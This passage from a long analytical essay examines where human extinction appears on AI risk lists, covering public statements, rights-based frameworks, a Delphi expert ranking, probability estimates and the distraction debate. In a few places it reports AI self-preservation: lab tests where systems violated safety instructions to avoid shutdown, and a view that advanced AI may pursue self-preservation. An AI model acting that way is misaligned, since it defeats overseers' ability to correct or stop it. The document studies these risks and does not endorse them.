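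| Deaths, with a very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues included zebras because they expected people to feel less strongly about the individual victims and so to think more about the loss of the species. The result fits that explanation. But few people who regret the extinction of zebras are thinking of all the happy zebras who will never live. They more likely value the species itself, which is closer to Frick's view than to the total view. Some participants may think about humans the same way.

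The reminder more than doubled the British figure, but some participants may have taken its wording ("please remember to consider" the long-term consequences) as a hint about the right answer. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to choose the second step. This may be because careful thought makes extinction seem uniquely bad, or only because people who do well on such tests differ in other ways.

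Another limitation is that participants who gave a different ranking never answered the main question. Among the Oxford students who received no further information, this excluded 34 out of 99. We don't know their reasons, but they would include anyone who considered extinction better than a ruined world, or better than no catastrophe at all. The percentages therefore leave out the people most likely to agree with Benatar.

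Coleman and colleagues later repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison between the two steps. About two thirds of their American participants said it would be bad, against 78% in the earlier study. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. This is some evidence that people object to more than the suffering, though a painless extinction could still involve killing everyone, so it is not the same as case C. Caviola co-wrote all three papers, so it would be useful for an unconnected team to repeat the comparison.

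How much people say they care about extinction also depends on how they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, 63% agreed. When another group ranked reducing that risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

These studies weaken the claim that neutrality is common sense, but they cannot show whether it is true. Popular intuitions can be hard to defend. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than everyone else, because this raised average welfare. Few philosophers would accept that judgment.

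In the British group that received no further information, 77% chose the first step, but the data cannot show whether they were mistaken. Schubert and colleagues' criticism that people neglect the long-term consequences is fair if the lives that extinction prevents matter morally. If Finneron-Burns is right that nobody is disadvantaged by not being created, participants who thought mainly about the people killed were right to do so.

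## Where extinction appears on AI risk lists

People who list the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what counts as a harm, but few of them mention Parfit or possible people. In this section, an AI risk list is any published taxonomy, ranking, treaty or statement about which harms from AI deserve attention. Only one of ten prominent lists from 2023 to 2026 has extinction as its subject. Most of the others leave extinction out of their headings or put it under a broader category, such as "catastrophe" or "loss of control" (when people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down).

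### Two public statements

The list that puts extinction first is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in May 2023. Its signatories want the whole world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

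The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad and does not mention future generations. A lawyer who cares only about the right to life could sign it because extinction would kill everyone alive, and so could a longtermist who is thinking of 10¹⁴ future lives. The signatories included Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, environmental writer Bill McKibben, and former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane.

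The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put it "on Scale with Nuclear War". The comparison makes more sense for someone counting deaths than for someone counting future lives, because nearly any pandemic or nuclear war would leave survivors (case A), whereas extinction would leave none (case B).

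The sentence gives no date or probability and doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety linked the danger to "advanced, future AI systems" and also called it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer. The sentence is therefore not evidence that the signatories thought discrimination or fraud unimportant. The Center kept the text short because it believed people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

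A second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement as building on earlier letters, including the Center's own.

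Extinction is much less prominent this time. It appears only in an introductory paragraph, not in the demand itself. The organisers mention people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally "even potential human extinction".

The word "even" suggests that the organisers may have put extinction last because they were building up to the worst outcome. Extinction was the main point for at least one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, he presents the proposal as a demand for proper safeguards, since the people developing the technology themselves see a significant chance that it will wipe out humanity. Someone who doubts that could still sign out of concern for jobs or civil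 liberties, which probably helped the organisers attract supporters as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement has since collected more than 71,000 signatures.

The two conditions for lifting the ban also rest on different ideas. The first, about safety and control, covers both extinction and a future in which people survive under machines they cannot control, so it is closer to Bostrom's idea of existential risk. The second, about public support, would keep the ban in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe. Someone who only added up well-being would have no direct reason to require public support. The requirement is much easier to explain by the complaint about risks that a few people impose on everyone else.

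### Lists built on rights

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which deals with technology companies, has published a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* that the taxonomy covers ten rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, equal treatment and the right to work.

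Extinction could not be a heading on a list of AI risks organized by human rights, whatever its compilers believed, because extinction is an event. An AI system that killed everyone would violate the right to life and end the enjoyment of all other rights, but it would appear under the same heading as a system that killed one patient by recommending the wrong drug. Such a list is useful to a company that wants to know whose rights its product might violate, but much less useful for comparing the sizes of disasters.

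The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The governments that negotiated it agreed on principles such as dignity, privacy, equality and reliability, but did not mention extinction. They also excluded national defence, and with it some of the uses of AI most likely to kill large numbers of people.

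The convention does require each government to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights. A system that a government believed might kill everyone would be a very clear case. But the government would be acting to protect the people alive at the time, and the convention doesn't treat the loss of later generations as an additional reason to act.

The commentary on the Maastricht Principles is the most surprising of the rights-based lists, because Basson and colleagues are concerned with the distant future. They discuss AI mainly in connection with surveillance, discrimination and unemployment. They use the phrase "existential risk" for weapons of mass destruction, but do not treat AI as one of the main examples of a threat to human survival. Their commentary covers developments only up to 30 September 2024, before much of the recent progress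 in AI.

A list of AI risks can take a long view and still omit extinction. The preamble to the Maastricht Principles refers to people born "decades, or many centuries in the future", and describes human generations as an "unbroken continuum" that new members continually renew. Since this description assumes that later generations will exist, the natural question about AI is what sort of society they will inherit. An AI system that spies on citizens or locks in discrimination could harm later generations for a very long time.

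### Lists that mix present harms with catastrophes

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, sorts risks by who or what is vulnerable to them: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. A catastrophe that killed everyone would belong under all four headings, and none is reserved for humanity as a whole. Sorting by vulnerability draws attention to people whom a list of technical failures might overlook, such as children or workers in poor countries, but it is less suited to a danger that threatens everyone.

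The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering extinction. Companies that sign the section on safety must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Extinction is not one of the four, but most accounts of how AI might cause it involve at least one of them. A company that took the code seriously would have to examine the main ways AI might cause extinction, but it would not have to say how bad extinction would be.

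The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader still. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that this series of reports covers threats from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control. Bengio, who led the 2026 report, also signed the 2023 statement.

Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, explains that the General Assembly created the UN's own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. In July 2026 it released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and a fuller report is due in 2027.

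The panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between rapidly improving AI and weak methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its two main kinds of example are that untrained people might use AI maliciously, from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel does not mention extinction in the summary. It lists financial manipulation and biotechnology in the same sentence as examples of catastrophe, so it is unclear how large a disaster it has in mind.

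Much of the rest of the summary is about who gains and who loses. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems. It also reports that sexual deepfakes disproportionately harm women and children, and that many harms fall hardest on people already disadvantaged. Concerns like these, about violated rights and unfair shares, take up far more space than the risk of catastrophe.

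The chairs were blunter than the summary when they spoke individually. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. He had signed a statement using the word "extinction" three years earlier, so its absence from the summary is poor evidence of what he believes. The panel's 40 members had to agree broadly on the text, and they say it covers some of the most pressing risks rather than all of them.

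### A ranking by 272 experts

None of these documents ranks the risks by severity. Saeri and colleagues set out to rank them in a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or published at least three substantial contributions on it. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

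The experts considered 24 risks from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and again assuming that governments and companies make reasonable and cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations").

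The five risks with the highest average severity were almost tied:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race to release AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
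| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming reasonable precautions, they put all 24 at 5% or more, but only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Their estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which many people associate with extinction, fell by eight points to 9%.

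These percentages cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. The differences within the top five also mean little, because the margins of error overlap. The margin is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%).

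Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the experts for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm. The ratings also reflect only what the experts thought in late 2025. The UN's panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would increase threefold to eightfold in the year after the survey.

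### How the scale treats extinction

Extinction is not one of the 24 risks. Most of them are sources of harm, such as a race between companies or a system that behaves unreliably. A few are outcomes, such as environmental harm and inequality, so Saeri and colleagues could in principle have included extinction too. But they took their categories from the existing database, so extinction could appear only in the severity scale. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

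| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more |

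A disaster that kills slightly over a million people and one that kills all 8.2 billion both score 5, although the second kills about 8,000 times as many. A financial loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, also scores 5. The word "extinction" appears in the scale's column for environmental damage, where "extinction of species" is an example of level 4, one level below the score for human extinction.

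The averages blur the picture further. Suppose an expert assesses four invented risks, each of which causes negligible harm if the disaster does not happen:

| Invented risk | Average severity | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software in cars, certain to kill 50 people | 3.00 | 50 |
| 10% chance of an epidemic that kills 2 million | 1.40 | 200,000 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 1.40 | 820 million |
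| 1% chance of extinction | 1.04 | 82 million |

The faulty software gets by far the highest score, and a one in a hundred chance of everyone dying looks almost negligible. This is because each level adds one point, while the number of deaths can grow by a factor of thousands from one level to the next. Saeri and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting the chance of catastrophe separately, which would put the faulty software last. But this does not distinguish the epidemic from extinction, since each has a 10% chance of catastrophe.

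Judging by the experts' comments, many high scores had little to do with mass death. One participant wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion in that time. These estimates may well be reasonable, but they concern financial losses, so a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information is almost no guide to the chance that false information will kill a million people, let alone everyone.

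Some participants did mention extinction, but under different headings. One, commenting on AI that pursues its own goals, imagined a system with access to a laboratory creating a virus that "leaks and kills humanity". Another raised extinction under failures of governance, arguing that AI companies have an incentive to rush because they would keep the profits but could not be held liable if everyone died. Even if the whole panel had thought extinction likely, its concern would have been spread over several rows of the results, mixed with fraud, power cuts and election interference.

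The vulnerability ratings also suggest that most experts were thinking of disasters with survivors. They rated AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated companies that develop AI only moderately to highly vulnerable, since these mostly face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations, and rated providers of computing power and data minimally vulnerable to most risks. These differences make sense for harms such as discrimination or scams, but extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else.

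The experts assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Human rights law makes a similar distinction between the people who need protection and the parties who owe it. The study covers people not yet born in much less detail. Its horizon ended in September 2030, and none of its ten kinds of harm refers to later generations. If people stopped having children because of AI, as in a version of case C, an expert could record this only as an "existential threat to humanity" in the column for physical harm.

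The scale does not fit any of the three ways of thinking about extinction very well. Someone who adds up well-being would keep counting deaths beyond one million, while a contractualist who compares people one by one would not add up deaths at all. Saeri and colleagues chose the scale because they needed a single one for 24 very different risks and feared that more levels would overburden the experts. They acknowledge that the kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

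How much this matters depends on what the results are for. A regulator deciding whether AI needs stricter rules may not care about the difference between a million deaths and eight billion, because a 10% chance of either within five years would be intolerable under many safety standards. But Saeri and colleagues also want to help people divide limited resources between risks, and the difference could change how they do so. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, so the threshold is not the only reason for the gap, but the gap shows that a probability of "catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing how many deaths count as one.

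The table brings the ten lists together.

| List | Where extinction stands | Who is harmed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | The subject of the statement | Everyone, by implication | None given |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Last in the introduction, absent from the demand | Workers, citizens, humanity | Companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade |
| UN human rights office's taxonomy | Not a heading, since the headings are ten rights | Holders of those rights | No fixed period |
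| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Not named | People whose rights AI affects, and democratic institutions | No fixed period |
| Maastricht commentary by Basson and colleagues | "Existential risk" refers to weapons of mass destruction | Present and future generations | Decades to centuries |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024 | No heading of its own | Individuals, society, the economy, the environment | No fixed period |
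| EU code of practice, 2025 | Not one of the four required risks, but loss of control is | The public and society | No fixed period |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Closest category is catastrophic loss of control | Individuals and society | Present and emerging risks |
| UN scientific panel, United Nations, 2026 | Summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" without naming extinction | Women, children, disadvantaged people, countries without their own AI | Present harms and the years ahead |
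| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Not one of the 24 risks, and shares the top level with a million deaths | Mainly AI users and the public | Five years, to September 2030 |

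## Why the lists disagree

The simplest explanation for these differences is that longtermists give far more moral weight to people who may never exist than human rights lawyers or theorists of justice do. But the lists' compilers may also disagree about how likely extinction is, or consider different time periods. Some may want evidence that would satisfy a court, or have a mandate that excludes the subject. Others may fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

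### Counting only people now alive

A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That puts extinction near the top of almost any ranking, even for someone who gives no weight to later generations. At a probability of one in a million, expected deaths fall to 8,200, fewer than from many ordinary dangers.

To find where the ranking flips, suppose AI is also certain to cause some other disaster that kills *D* people. If only living people count, extinction is the greater danger when its probability exceeds *D* divided by 8.2 billion. Counting future people too adds them to the 8.2 billion and lowers that threshold. The table uses two figures from the discussion of longtermism: 40 billion expected future lives if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, and the more hopeful 10¹⁴.

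| Deaths from the other disaster | Crossover if only living people count | With 40 billion future lives | With 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 82 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The top level of the Delphi scale begins with disasters that kill a million people. Extinction is a greater danger than a disaster of that size if its probability is above 1 in 8,200, whether or not future people count. If its probability is below 1 in 100 million, extinction is the lesser danger even when 10¹⁴ future lives are counted. Moral views about future people decide the ranking only between those two probabilities. At 1 in a million, for example, the disaster that kills a million people is about 120 times worse if only living people count, but extinction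 is 100 times worse if the future lives count too.

Contractualists, who do not add up deaths, would regard a 1% chance of death as a weaker complaint than certain death, so they could rank a medical system that is sure to kill a few patients above a 1% risk of extinction. This is a moral reason to rank extinction lower that has nothing to do with future people, but it is not a reason to leave extinction out. A 1% chance of death is roughly an average person's lifetime risk of dying on the roads, which governments spend a great deal to reduce. It is hard to justify listing biased recruitment software but not a risk of that size to every person on Earth.

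### How likely people think extinction is

Most published estimates for this century are far above 1 in 8,200. The best known comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The 1,321 respondents who estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

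That question combines extinction with outcomes that people would survive, so the 5% is closer to an estimate of existential risk. Still, if extinction made up a fifth of it, that would be 1%, or 82 million expected deaths. Some researchers object to such surveys altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received one of about 20,000 invitations and declined because he thought such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

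The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated, under two scenarios, the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Since 10% of humanity is 820 million people, multiplying each median forecast by 820 million gives a minimum number of expected deaths.

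| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Minimum expected deaths | Rapid progress | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 660,000 | 1% | 8.2 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 8.2 million | 5% | 41 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 16 million | 10% | 82 million |

A catastrophe on this scale could leave billions of survivors, so these are not forecasts of extinction. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance of both, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts among them put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, a figure that Saeri and colleagues also cite. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. If extinction makes up a quarter of the 2026 experts' catastrophe risk, as it did for the 2022 AI experts, their forecasts for 2100 imply a chance of extinction between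 0.5% and 2.5%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% means 31 million expected deaths.

People who work on AI safety often give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people hear it as they would a one in ten chance of a plane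 crash.

None of these numbers resembles a measured accident rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that humans are so different from other species that no past extinction is a useful guide, and that estimates for unprecedented technologies depend mainly on experts' subjective judgments. Estimates also vary greatly with who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average. Language models' estimates vary much less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median estimate from 241 models was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models are trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

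Disagreement about the probability of extinction is large enough to explain why the lists differ. Researchers' estimates in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, and someone whose estimate is near 0% does not need a moral theory to leave extinction out. But nobody has asked most of the people who wrote the lists for their estimates.

### What researchers worry about, and why they disagree

Someone can give extinction a high probability without it being their main concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). At least fifteen worries were more common than existential risk, though one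 of them (4%) was whether people can keep AI aligned with human values and under control.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey if researchers rank dangers by expected deaths. Even a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. The two groups of researchers may have differed, since only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey. But people can also believe that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and worry more about one that is already under way. Some may not take their own 5% estimate seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues think that probability questions hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views, and they argue that policymakers should concentrate on risks the public already cares about.

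*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find the source of the disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while those in the other expect advanced systems to act as agents with their own drives, including self-preservation. Respondents also rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

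Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

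That explanation seems too generous to people who worry about AI. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read the safety literature. Field had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, and their opinions barely changed. The sample was also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the work.

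Experts in Field's survey disagreed about how AI will behave, which is a factual question. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of the sceptics did not dismiss the subject. However, none of the survey's nine statements was about future generations, so the results cannot show how much moral views matter. Field compared people by job rather than by discipline, and O'Donovan and colleagues looked at gender, sector and attitudes, so neither survey shows whether lawyers think extinction less likely than computer scientists do.

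### Five years or a century

The period a list covers can change its ranking. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100 but only 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030. This reduces the expected deaths from 31 million to 8,200. The same forecasters, with the same beliefs and moral views, could therefore put extinction near the top of a list that runs to 2100 and leave it off one that ends in 2030.

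This helps explain the Delphi study, whose horizon was September 2030. It also gives regulators a reason to leave extinction off a list about products already on sale. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. The argument is weaker if progress is fast. On the 2026 panel's forecasts for the rapid scenario, even a list ending in 2030 would have to deal with at least 8.2 million expected deaths.

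A short time horizon cannot explain why Basson and colleagues, who think in centuries, discuss AI mainly as a source of surveillance, discrimination and unemployment. It also does not explain the Council of Europe's convention, which has no end date.

### Legal proof and official mandates

Courts usually require a danger to be foreseeable, imminent and traceable to a particular state, and extinction from AI would have trouble meeting the second requirement. But a danger doesn't have to meet a court's requirements to be included in a list. The Human Rights Committee told states to destroy their nuclear weapons without requiring that nuclear war be imminent, and the International Court of Justice wrote about the end of all civilisation. Lawyers name dangers of this size when they find the evidence convincing, as they do for nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities.

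So the legal explanation depends partly on probability. It is becoming less persuasive, because an AI company could hardly call a danger unforeseeable after its own head of alignment had announced it publicly. Attribution might also be easier than for climate change, since only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

Official mandates are a better-supported explanation, because some of the same people worked on different documents. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then co-chaired a UN panel whose summary does not use the word. World leaders warned of "existential risks" in the Pact for the Future but left the phrase out of the Declaration on Future Generations, which they adopted at the same meeting. ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote a review of what could kill everyone and also co-authored the Delphi study, which has no separate heading for extinction. Probably none of them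 changed their moral views between one text and the next. They were writing for different purposes and often had to agree on the wording with many other people.

A mandate is still only part of the explanation, because someone chose it. The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention could have covered national defence or named extinction. They may have chosen not to because they thought extinction unlikely, or because they wanted a treaty that many countries would sign.

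### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

The last explanation is that authors leave extinction out on purpose because they think discussing it does harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a similar view when it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

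The critics' strongest argument is that AI is already harming people we could help. Someone who loses a job or a prison appeal because of a biased algorithm exists now, can prove what happened and would benefit from a remedy that we already know how to provide. Regulators have limited staff and money, so work on a hypothetical machine takes time away from helping that person. A 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, adds that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. That image also lets a small and similar group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Critics from the global South make a related point about whose suffering counts. The paper that reports the House of Lords' view argues that disinformation, which has already done harm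 in Kenya and elsewhere, matters much more there than a catastrophe that wealthy countries fear.

Part of this case is a claim about attention, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

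Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

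These are good experiments on a narrow question. A person can raise two ratings at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between two places. Reading five headlines also differs from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar judgment, that the results are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

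The claims about money and power are harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through them step by step and finds several doubtful causal links. For example, investment in AI rose while people were talking about extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The 2025 AI summit in Paris may now make a useful test possible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from existential risks at the summit, and approves of this while resources are so limited. If the critics are right, more money and staff should have gone to present harms afterwards.

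Campaigners may also play down extinction because it does not win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. That could be one reason the Future of Life Institute mentioned extinction last in its 2025 statement, after jobs and civil liberties.

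On the other side, a supporter of human rights can argue that a list without extinction omits the gravest possible violation of the right to life. An AI that killed everyone would violate that right 8.2 billion times. Victims of a biased algorithm can appeal or receive compensation, but extinction leaves no remedy, so prevention is the only protection the law can offer. This argument does not depend on any claim about future people. Listing extinction under a general heading for the right to life does not fully answer it, because a company working through the list may check its product for fatal errors without asking whether the product could help to kill everyone.

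A separate question is how likely extinction must be to belong on a list. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be for us to take it seriously. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger must therefore be extremely sure, and Price thinks the editors of Nature could not have had the expertise to be that sure. Price also considers the objection that such a rule would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome, and replies that the risk estimates for AI are very far from tiny.

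Price is right that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. But a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction corresponds to only 820 expected deaths among people now alive, so we can use the rule to decide which risks deserve attention, but not which should come first. Precautions can also do harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the argument that stakes this high could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government, so human rights lawyers have reason to be careful about putting extinction at the top. Both sides could accept much of this, since Price wants the same community to work on present and future risks, and a list can include extinction without ranking it first.

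### Which explanations hold up

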